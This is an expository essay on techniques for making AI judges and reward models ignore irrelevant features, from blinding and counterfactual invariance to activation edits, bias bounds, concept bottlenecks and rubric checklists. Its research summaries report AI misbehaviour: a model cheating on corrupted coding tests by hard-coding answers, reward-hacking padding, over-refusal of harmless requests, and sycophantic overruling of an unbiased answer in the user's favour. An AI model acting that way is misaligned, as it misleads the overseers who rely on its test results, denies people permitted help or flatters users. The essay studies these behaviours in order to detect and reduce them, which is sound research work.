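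Asking a model to be careful and impartial works no better when the feature to ignore is the order of evidence. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one incriminating and one exonerating passage. After reading both, the models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. About half the time, they also had to rate it after the first passage. The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating passage came last, alongside figures from an earlier experiment on people, many of them judges and lawyers.

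| | One rating at the end | Extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |

GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o or the people, but order still had some effect. Bessis and colleagues tried three other prompts, which told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason meticulously, or to be ready to justify its rating. The meticulous prompt reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, while the justification prompt increased GPT-5.2's by 0.39. None of the three told the model to disregard order, so the experiment shows only that general instructions to judge well are unreliable.

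### Hiding the feature

Blinding removes the need to disregard a known fact, but it has to happen before the model sees the case. In another of their tests, Christian and Mazor added a redacted version of each case to the conversation after the full version, and asked the model to consider only the redacted text. Significant differences between groups disappeared, but GPT-4.1's answers still differed from its blind ones by 7.25 logits on average. They still depended on the full version, which remained in the conversation.

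A language model that has seen an excluded fact can send the redacted case for decision to a fresh copy of itself, which has the same weights but hasn't seen the fact. Human courts do something similar by having one judge rule on evidence and another decide the case, but the second judge is a different person with different views.

Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for making such calls, but the models seldom used it unprompted. GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked to answer as if it did not know them. It almost never used the tool when told only not to discriminate. Its redactions never stated the person's race or gender outright, but a third of those made under the instruction to ignore them left in a "he" or "she". Some calls to the copy omitted the question.

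The researchers therefore supplied a correct redaction and the copy's answer themselves. Both models then mostly adopted that answer. Their final answers were closer to the blind answers than they had been under any instruction, and significant differences between groups disappeared.

In the disputes, the models deferred less often. GPT-4.1 followed its blind copy 83% of the time when the copy had sided with the user, but 76% when it had sided against the user. Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they could see an unbiased answer and overruled it. The gap shows favouritism, but it doesn't show that the models were aware of it. A model that finds an argument more convincing when it is labelled as the user's would also overrule the copy more often when the copy sided against the user, without recognising why.

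A designer can prevent the first model from overruling its copy by making the copy's answer final. But redaction sometimes removes something the decision needs, and then nobody can notice the omission. As a compromise, the designer can let the first model overrule its copy but record each time it does. The calls to the copy are in plain language, so an auditor can read both the redacted case and the answer the first model rejected.

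Some features can't be hidden. Evidence has to come in some order, for example, and redaction can't remove that order. A designer can instead present the case in one order and then the reverse, and average the two ratings, as Christian and Mazor did with the two sides of each dispute. This requires twice as many ratings. A case with ten pieces of evidence has more than three million possible orders, so in practice a designer would average over a random sample of them.

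The more common difficulty is that other inputs reveal the hidden feature. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and in the same cities. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. An employer could delete the college too, but someone would then have to decide whether to delete each club, prize and place name.

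### Training the model not to respond

With a short list of inputs, a builder can fit a model with the protected trait included and then average it out. An essay offers no such list, so researchers have tried to build the indifference into training. The property they want is counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define precisely. Let X be the text, Z the feature that should not matter, and f the model. Write X(z) for the text we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed fixed. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

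f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of values z and z′, except perhaps in cases with probability zero.

Nobody can observe both the review someone wrote after loving a film and the one they would have written after hating it. A program can sometimes produce a passable substitute for the missing text by changing a name or a pronoun, but it can't easily rewrite a whole review in another mood. Veitch and colleagues therefore identify a pattern that any invariant model must show in ordinary data, and penalise the model during training for departing from it. The right pattern depends on the causal relationships behind the data.

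For example, a model might predict from the text of a film review whether the writer liked the film, with Z as the film's genre. The label comes before the text in this case, because the writer's opinion shaped the review. If 80% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews are favourable, a perfect model's predictions will correctly show the same difference. But the model should treat a favourable comedy review and a favourable horror review the same way, so the penalty should compare genres only among reviews with the same label. A penalty that forced the genres' overall averages to match would introduce errors into a perfect model's predictions.

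The reverse holds when the text comes before the label. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and Z is whether the review is upbeat. Suppose a review's helpfulness score is its level of detail, plus 1 if it concerns a book, because book buyers vote more generously. Suppose also that all book reviews are upbeat, no other reviews are, and both groups are equally detailed on average. An invariant model would predict helpfulness from detail alone, so its average prediction would be the same for both groups. But among reviews with a helpfulness score of 3, the upbeat ones have a detail level of 2 and the others 3. Comparing reviews with the same label would therefore wrongly penalise the invariant model.

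If f(X) is the model's score and Y the label, an invariant model makes f(X) independent of Z given Y in the first example, and independent of Z outright in the second. Fairness researchers call these conditions equalised odds and demographic parity, and often treat them as rival definitions of fairness. Veitch and colleagues show that the same requirement can imply either one, depending on how the data arose. In the text-first case, equalised odds can apply instead if the link between label and feature comes from how the sample was selected rather than from a shared cause such as generous book buyers.

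The scholarship marks are like the helpfulness votes because readers gave them after reading the essays. If the foundation used a penalty from research on film reviews, its model might get worse.

Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT, a small and now old language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. In one task, they hid a meaningless signal in the words "the" and "a", then flipped it to see whether predictions changed. With the matching penalty, 1.4% of predictions changed. With the mismatched penalty, at least 2.8% changed, and accuracy fell when the penalty was strong. In a more natural test, they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones where mood should not have mattered. On data where the label came first, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than no penalty did.

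The matching penalty helps when the relationship between the feature and the label changes after training. In the helpfulness data, label and mood agreed in 30% of the training reviews. On test reviews where they agreed 80% of the time, the ordinary model did worse than guessing, because it had learned that they usually disagree. Models with the penalty kept their accuracy much better across test sets. They were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, where mood helped to predict the label. A foundation that tested its model only on last year's essays would see this lower accuracy but not the benefit.

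Meeting the condition does not guarantee invariance. A model's scores can have the right distribution in each group and still change for individual cases when Z changes, if the changes cancel out. The method also needs a record of Z, or a reasonable substitute for it, for the training cases. It also assumes that the part of the text that Z does not affect is statistically independent of Z. If the two share a cause, the penalty discards more than it should.

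### Splitting a reward model in two

Builders of reward models often don't know which features to penalise. CausalRM, the causal reward model of Yang and colleagues, is designed to work without a list of them. A standard reward model turns a question and answer into many numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score. CausalRM first compresses the numbers into two smaller sets, one "causal" and one "non-causal", and passes only the causal set to the final layer.

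Four training objectives shape the split. The causal part must predict which answers people preferred. A penalty on the amount of information in the causal part helps keep out anything this prediction doesn't need. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training adjusts that part to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original list, so the non-causal part has to hold whatever the causal part discards.

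| | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer, mathematics | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Same, unfamiliar mathematics sets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Picks the preferred answer, dialogue | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Same, unfamiliar dialogue sets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Correct answers from a model trained on the scores | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Same, unfamiliar mathematics sets | 83.1% | 89.6% |

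Final answers improved substantially, but another recent method, which does not split the representation, reached 72.5% and 88.5% in the last two rows, so the split may account for only a small part of the gain. CausalRM's scores barely changed with the length of an answer, unlike those of the other reward models.

"Causal" is a misleading word for what the training selects, because the procedure doesn't test whether a feature caused a person's preference or makes an answer better. If people chose longer answers because they were in a hurry, length would predict their choices, and the training would reward putting it in the causal part, which the score uses. The second predictor doesn't prevent this, because it removes predictive information from the part that the score ignores. Making the score ignore length would require removing length from the part that the score uses.

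This makes the model's resistance to the planted opening phrase rather surprising. The phrase predicted people's recorded choices, so training should have preserved it. A rival model with the information penalty but no split lost 4.0 points of accuracy, much closer to CausalRM's 1.7 than to the standard model's 11.4. Much of the protection therefore probably comes from compression, which seems to discourage a model from relying on one crude cue when richer evidence is available. It is not obvious why compression would work against a cue as informative as quality itself.

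### Editing what the model represents

A language model represents each word fragment it reads as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations. For example, shifting the activations along one direction makes the model process the text more like a woman's writing and less like a man's. If engineers can find that direction, they can remove the information from the activations without changing the text.

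Early methods, known as concept erasure, aimed to stop any linear classifier from recovering a protected trait from a model's representations, which are lists of numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Karvonen and Marks describe a method called LEACE, which achieves this aim exactly by making the average representation the same for each group. This guarantee does not cover classifiers that combine the numbers in more complicated ways, as a language model does. The early methods also suited systems that represent a text as a single list of numbers. A modern chatbot produces a list for every fragment of text at every layer, and there are seldom labels marking which fragments carry the concept.

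For their hiring models, Karvonen and Marks used a simpler edit. They ran each model on invented decision scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. They then found the midpoint b between the groups' average positions along u. Whenever the model later reads a real application, the edit replaces each activation v with

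v − (v · u − b)u,

where v · u is the position of v along u. If activations for one group average 4 along this direction and those for the other average 2, the midpoint is 3. An activation at 3.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 2.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end at 3. Everything at right angles to u stays as it was.

Setting the position to zero would be even simpler, but it badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. Zero can lie far outside the range a model normally produces, while the midpoint is a value that might plausibly occur.

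Across four open models, the edit reduced racial and gender gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked on the résumés that revealed race only through a college. This is impressive because the directions came from artificial scenarios that signalled race explicitly, and an earlier attempt by other researchers had roughly halved racial bias but transferred poorly between prompts. The college result also supports Karvonen and Marks's view that the models favoured certain colleges because of race, and not just prestige or location.

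The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 model. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet usually lacks. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and they left out detailed job descriptions. A direction also captures any other differences between the groups in the scenarios used to find it. If the invented women had more often been nurses, the edit would have removed some information about nursing too.

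### Finding features that earn undeserved reward

Similar techniques can target reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that has been trained on a reward and the version from before that training. It trains a new network to pick out one answer by the trained model from a set in which the others are by the earlier version. The network's score serves as an estimate of what the training rewarded. In tests where the researchers knew the real reward, the estimate's rank correlation with it was between 0.81 and 0.89.

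They next use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. This turns the estimated reward into a sum, with each feature contributing its activation times a fixed weight. To find suspicious features, they compare each feature's average contribution on known examples of hacking with its usual contribution:

(average on hacked examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation.

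The method flags a feature if it raises the reward on hacked examples and its contribution there is more than 2 standard deviations above its usual contribution. Suppose a feature for restating the question usually adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.15, but adds 0.5 on hacked examples. That is 2.7 standard deviations above usual, so the method flags it. A feature for helpfulness that usually adds 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and adds 1.2 on hacked examples is 0.5 standard deviations above usual. The method does not flag it, even though it adds more to the reward.

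For answers padded to gain reward, this procedure flagged 22 features in four families: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For models that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the models with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. With a penalty on length alone, the models still refused 16.8% of harmless requests.

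These experiments used small models, and the repair comes after the flawed training. It also relies on 100 to 500 examples that somebody has labelled as hacking. The comparison can show that caveats are unusually common in those examples, but whether a particular caveat is unnecessary depends on the subject of the answer.

One can also edit the model being judged so that it stops exploiting the judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding answers for the faulty tests. It cheated on 27% of the tasks. From a small number of labelled transcripts, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that separated sentences where it decided to cheat from those where it declined to. They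 then capped activations along that direction, pulling any above a threshold back to it and leaving the rest unchanged. This disturbs ordinary reasoning less than shifting every activation by the same amount.

Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss on uncorrupted versions of the tasks. A different edit, adding a direction found by optimisation, reduced cheating to zero. But putting a list of principles against reward hacking in the prompt reduced it to 2% and required no access to the model's internals.

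That success conflicts less than it seems to with the failures of instruction in hiring, because ignoring a candidate's race is much harder than not cheating. Cheating on a test is an act, and a model that understands the rule can avoid it. To ignore race, the model has to work out what its answer would have been without that information. Meek and colleagues warn that prompts may become less effective over long tasks or when another prompt contradicts them. They tested one model, mainly on one set of programming tasks.

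### Limiting how far a feature can move the score

If an unwanted feature can't be removed, it may be enough to know that its effect is small. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a guarantee of this kind for LLM judges. Take a batch of answers, D, and let D′ be the same batch after a random change to one answer that should not affect its score, such as new formatting. If M is the adjusted judge, which returns a list of scores, the guarantee is

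Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ.

The chance that the change moves the scores by more than a tolerance τ is at most δ. The procedure first makes many such changes and measures how far the judge's scores move. It then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds a calibrated amount of random noise.

Adding noise is an idea from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that uses noise to hide any one person's data. Here, however, the guarantee does not come from the noise. The theorem holds for any amount of noise up to a maximum, and the same argument works without noise. The argument requires the typical movement in the scores, measured as a root mean square, to be less than τ divided by √(2/δ).

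This requirement is strict. With a tolerance of 0.5 points and a 1% chance of failure, √(2/δ) is about 14, so typical movements must be below 0.035 points. If reformatting typically moves a score by 0.2 points, the procedure must shrink the differences between scores to less than 18% of their original size, which reduces a 2-point lead to about 0.35 points. For a batch of 500 answers, the formula allows noise with a standard deviation of at most about 0.014 points per score.

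Shrinking every score by the same proportion reduces the effects of formatting and quality equally. If a bulleted list lifted a weak answer above a strong one before the adjustment, it still does so afterwards, unless the noise reverses their order. Feuer and colleagues report that the adjusted scores correlated between 61% and 99% with the original rankings. They present this as evidence that the method keeps the useful signal. That may be true, but where the ranking stays the same, the bias also remains.

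The guarantee is more useful when the size of a score matters. If the foundation paid each applicant in proportion to the mark, limiting the effect of formatting on the mark would limit its effect on the payment. Compressed scores also give readers a reason not to make much of a small lead. The guarantee is less useful for awarding ten scholarships to the ten highest marks, because only the ranking counts.

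Feuer and colleagues state that the guarantee covers one fixed batch of answers and the kinds of change that somebody has measured. It extends to an unknown bias only if that bias moves the scores no more than the measured changes do, which nobody can check until someone identifies the bias.

### Deciding what the model should ignore

Testing a judge's sensitivity to formatting requires two versions of an answer that differ in format but are equal in merit. Turning a paragraph into a list may change both. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people tend to prefer lists, so a judge that rewards them may partly be rewarding clarity. The mathematics of the bound is the same whether the feature is noise or part of what the judge is meant to assess.

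Invariance makes the same question harder to answer, because a feature can influence an outcome in several ways. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a reviewer whose enthusiasm leads them to write a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. A model that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore the extra detail, because the same reviewer would not have supplied it if they had been less enthusiastic. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model can discard information that would have improved its predictions in every setting it might face. They say the analyst must judge whether an association is spurious based on how the model will be used.

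The scholarship foundation would face this problem if it asked for marks that don't depend on the writer's school. Hiding the school's name would stop a famous name from raising a mark, but a pupil whom the school had taught to argue clearly would still do well. Full counterfactual invariance requires the mark to be the same as if the pupil had gone to a different school, so it removes credit for the teaching. Hiding the name suits a prize for the best essay, while full invariance might suit a scholarship for promise, if anyone could estimate what the pupil would have written elsewhere. Engineers can pursue either policy, but the foundation has to choose which one it wants.

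Making a model ignore a feature also requires knowing that the feature might affect its judgments. Researchers list race, gender, length and flattery because people have complained about them for years. Few people would have thought to add surname initials before somebody compared millions of marks.

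## Judging only by listed criteria

A permit list would protect the scholarship foundation even from influences nobody has noticed yet. It works only if the judge keeps to the list and the listed criteria are enough to decide the case.

### Checklists and concept bottlenecks

The most familiar kind of permit list is a rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how many rubrics are now checklists of yes-or-no questions, which developers use to evaluate AI models and to reward them during training. An essay checklist might ask whether every date is correct and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Some systems add up the answers, while others use an all-must-pass rule, under which a single "no" fails the essay.

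A judge with a rubric still reads the whole essay, and only the instruction restricts it to the listed criteria. A concept bottleneck model has the restriction built into its structure. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the usual design, which has two parts. The first takes the raw input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores a set of named concepts, such as whether the wings are black. The second receives only those scores and predicts the species. A user who spots a wrong concept score can correct it and see whether the prediction changes.

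In the foundation's case, the first part would score each essay for accuracy, argument and clarity. The second part would turn those scores into a mark, without receiving the essay's length or the writer's school.

### How unlisted information gets through

In practice, the concept scores often contain more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose half of past essays had a sound argument and half, independently, were original, and readers gave a distinction only to essays with both qualities. The foundation's model has one listed concept, sound argument. Someone who knew only whether each essay's argument was sound could predict the distinctions correctly at most 75% of the time, because only half of the essays with sound arguments received one.

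But a concept score is usually a probability, and the builder often trains both parts of the model together. The first part can then learn to score sound arguments at 0.95 in original essays and 0.80 in unoriginal ones. Both scores round to "yes", so an auditor would see nothing odd. The second part can tell the two scores apart, so it predicts every distinction correctly.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts, which here is 25 percentage points. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a measure based on information instead:

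leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here y is the outcome, c is the true value of the concept and ĉ is the model's score for it. H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much knowing a quantity reduces that uncertainty. In the example, the initial uncertainty is 0.81 bits. The true concept removes 0.31 bits and the leaky score removes all 0.81, so leakage is 0.62. A companion measure tests whether scores contain too much information about one another, such as an argument score that also reveals the clarity score.

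A low leakage score is not evidence that the listed concepts determine a model's verdict. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest design it covers. It reports only 0.002 for a design that bypasses its concepts and predicts the label directly from the image.

Rounding every concept score to 0 (no) or 1 (yes) before passing it to the second part partly fixes this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls models that do this hard concept bottleneck models. In the example, both kinds of essay would get a 1, and accuracy would return to 75%. Information about originality could still get through in borderline cases, because the first part could learn to score those arguments just high enough to round up to 1 when the essay is original.

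### The case for some leakage

The leaked fact in the example was originality, which the foundation probably should have listed. If past readers had favoured one famous school instead, every number would have been the same. The leakage measures don't distinguish between a proper reason that the list left out and an improper one that it was meant to exclude.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the first kind is common, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that builders should permit "benign leakage". One test used a standard collection of bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. A strict model, limited to those concepts, correctly identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model, which could also store other useful information in 500 unlabelled numbers, identified 73.3%. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga penalised the second model for mistakes it made after receiving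 the true concept values, which pushed it to keep relying on the concepts.

The leaky model did keep relying on the concepts. On average, the leaky and strict models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two strict models trained from different starting points. The leaky model also recognised the concepts about as well as the strict one, and correcting its concept scores improved its predictions.

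This argument works well for bird identification, where the label is the true species and there are few improper ways to get it right. In the foundation's model, the 500 unlabelled numbers could encode the writer's school, sex and surname, and training would make them do so if that helped to predict past marks. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can let a model exploit spurious correlations, but sets the problem aside as one that affects neural networks generally. It does, but leakage would still remove the protection for anyone who adopted a permit list to guard against those correlations.

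### Whether LLM judges keep to their rubrics

An LLM judge has no bottleneck to inspect, so researchers have to infer from its verdicts whether it followed the rubric. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, propose a measure called schematic adherence. Their judges compared pairs of answers to difficult questions. For each pair, a judge gave separate scores for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict. If o is the verdict on pair i and f₁ to f₅ are the five scores, a regression finds the weights β that best fit

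oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ,

where ε is whatever the scores fail to explain. A second regression adds the squares and products of the scores, to allow for judges who, for example, give credit for style only when an answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the share of the variance in verdicts that the better-fitting regression explains.

| Judge | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
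| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

In their later work on limiting bias, Feuer and colleagues attribute the unexplained share to factors outside the rubric. The regression cannot establish that, because inconsistent judging would also leave variance unexplained. If a judge added up the five scores faithfully and an equal amount of random variation was then added to the verdict, half the variance would be unexplained without any hidden criterion. The prompt also told the judges to reconsider the weights for each subject, so a single set of weights might fit badly even for a judge that followed the instructions. And when the software couldn't extract a judge's answer, it recorded "no preference", which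 could also add to the unexplained variance.

Schematic adherence can also overstate how closely a judge follows the listed criteria. If a famous school's name raised an essay's scores for accuracy, argument and clarity, and the judge then added up those scores, its adherence would be perfect. The unlisted feature would have entered through the listed scores, as in a leaky bottleneck. The data show some sign of this, since most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Good answers tend to be good in several ways, but such a close correlation between safety and conciseness is surprising.

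The models in the table are all old, but newer judges also depart from human ratings, and they often make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave identical criteria to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only probabilities. On all seven sets of cases with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human raters. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the other three gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

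Random noise would not produce shared errors like these. The models may have learned the same unlisted preferences. But Rao and Callison-Burch point out that on six of the seven sets all four models scored lower than the human raters on average, which could happen if the raters followed unwritten conventions. In that case, the list of criteria was incomplete, and the models followed it more closely than the raters did.

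*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examines whether verdicts depend on how a rubric's levels are numbered, which clearly should not matter. The experimenters reversed the numbering, so that a 5 might mean what a 1 had meant, but left the descriptions unchanged. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. To account for randomness, they also ran each judge twice on the original rubric. Across 35 combinations of judge and test set, agreement was never higher after reversing the numbers than after repeating the run, and the reversal affected every judge to some degree.

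A small, older judge model had trouble with the meaning of the criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a language model reverse criteria for medical answers, so that an answer that met the original criterion would fail the reversed one. Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. Repeating this test on current models would be useful.

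### When the list does not settle the case

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still have no basis for choosing a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A says that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, each scored as a pass (1) or a fail (0), and gives no weights.

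| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Total for B** | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, but they pick opposite winners, so a judge who names a winner must have added something to the rubric. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the judge doesn't declare the addition. The term describes the verdict, not the judge's intentions.

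The rubric's author can avoid the problem by setting a range for the weights instead of exact values, and checking whether the same answer wins under every weighting in that range. Suppose each of the four weights must be between 0.20 and 0.40. An answer that wins on three criteria and loses on one is ahead by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the rubric supports it. In the travel example, each answer wins on two criteria, so either could be ahead by 0.20. The judge should then decline to choose, or state an extra premise that decides between them.

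Pan and colleagues tested whether models withhold a verdict when they should. They gave six open models, with reasoning switched off, the exact result of comparing two answers on every criterion. The researchers told the models to withhold a verdict whenever criteria conflicted, and not to decide by counting which answer won on more of them. All six got every case without a conflict right. In the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Some of those choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and all of these favoured the answer that won on more criteria, despite the instruction.

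Models that reason before answering made this mistake in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But following a stated rule is easier than noticing that one is missing. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the full text of pairs of answers, including 400 presentations in which the criteria conflicted. When told to withhold a verdict on conflicts, it did so every time. When the instructions left trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, although its own scores showed a conflict in all 176. In 119 of those, it gave no premise that would justify the choice. The two conditions also differed in output format, which may account for some of the difference.

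Different models can fill such a gap very differently. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which researchers asked five AI systems whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arose and damages would fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. Legal scholars have long disagreed about this question, and a company that chooses a model on price also chooses an answer to it, probably without knowing.

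Even when a rule fully specifies how to combine scores, people must still use judgement to assign them. Pan and colleagues used a collection of human ratings in which several people had compared the same answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each had also given an overall preference. They applied a rule that picks an answer only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Using a person's own scores, the rule's choice contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Using the average of the other raters' scores, it did so in 28.8%. Raters could agree on the criteria and the rule and still reach different verdicts because they disagreed about how helpful or truthful an answer was.

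### Irrelevant items and missing ones

A list can also contain criteria that don't belong on it. Asgari and colleagues simulated 12 cloud-computing systems with known security weaknesses and wrote correct and flawed reports about each. They compared two checklists, and a report had to pass every check on a list to be accepted. Both checklists caught every flawed report, but 96% of the correct reports passed the six checks that a person had written for each system, while only 4% passed the twelve that Claude Opus 5.5 had written.

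Most of the generated checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave similar results when judging with the same checklist. Small faults in a checklist also accumulate. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten. With another generated checklist, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

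An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the fault. That second checklist caught 98.6% of flawed reports under the all-must-pass rule, so it would be right 89% of the time on a test set in which 90% of reports were flawed. On a balanced set it would be right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

Removing the checklist did not solve the problem either. When asked only for a verdict, the judges passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed an important weakness. Nothing had prompted them to look for omissions. The best practical argument for a list is probably that it makes the judge check things it would otherwise overlook.

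Missing items are harder to find than irrelevant ones because they don't produce a visible failure. Asgari and colleagues added another weakness to each system after the checklists were finished. They also had Claude Opus revise its checklist using 36 reports labeled only pass or fail. Opus dropped some irrelevant requirements and added a broad question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. The revised checklist caught all the reports that omitted the new weakness. The researchers then asked Claude models to review the checklist again without labels. The models deleted the broad question as too vague, and the share of these omissions caught fell to between 8% and 25%.

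The vague criterion was the only one that covered what nobody had foreseen, but a reviewer who wants precise criteria will naturally remove it. Asgari and colleagues assess which checks are worth keeping by dividing the credit for catching each flawed report equally among the checks that failed it, and the blame for each wrongly failed report in the same way. Of 186 checks that the models deleted during review, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had ever failed a correct report.

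Generating a longer list of criteria has limited benefit. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) compared criteria that GPT-5.6-sol proposed for reviewing company acquisitions and other business deals with expert-written lists of 58 to 73 criteria. The full pool of proposals covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. The 60 proposals that the system chose as its best covered only 34.9%, although a different 60 from the same pool would have covered 87.6%.

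The system ranked a proposal higher if many others resembled it. An unusual but important requirement would therefore rank low, and a human author is also most likely to forget that kind. A better ranking method might close much of the gap. The experiment covered four tasks, and a language model decided which criteria matched.

### Judges who look beyond the law

If lists are always incomplete, that is a reason to let judges go beyond them. Legislators can't foresee every situation, so a rule can sometimes defeat its own purpose. A judge with discretion can take this into account, while one who may consider only the listed facts must apply the rule anyway. The best-known evidence on how human and AI judges use discretion comes from two legal experiments that researchers first ran on American federal judges.

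*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the conviction, and they varied the defendant's personal characteristics, which had no legal bearing on the appeal. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two versions of the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

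Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the same case to GPT-4o. It followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the 31 human judges had done the reverse. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make it decide more like a human judge. Law students in the same experiment had also followed precedent.

The second experiment concerned a car accident in which the parties had links to more than one state, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Only one of the two possible laws capped the damages. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide. Some judges worked under a fixed rule for choosing the law, and others under a looser standard. The law had at best a weak effect on their decisions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-5,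 which applied the correct law in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the judges.

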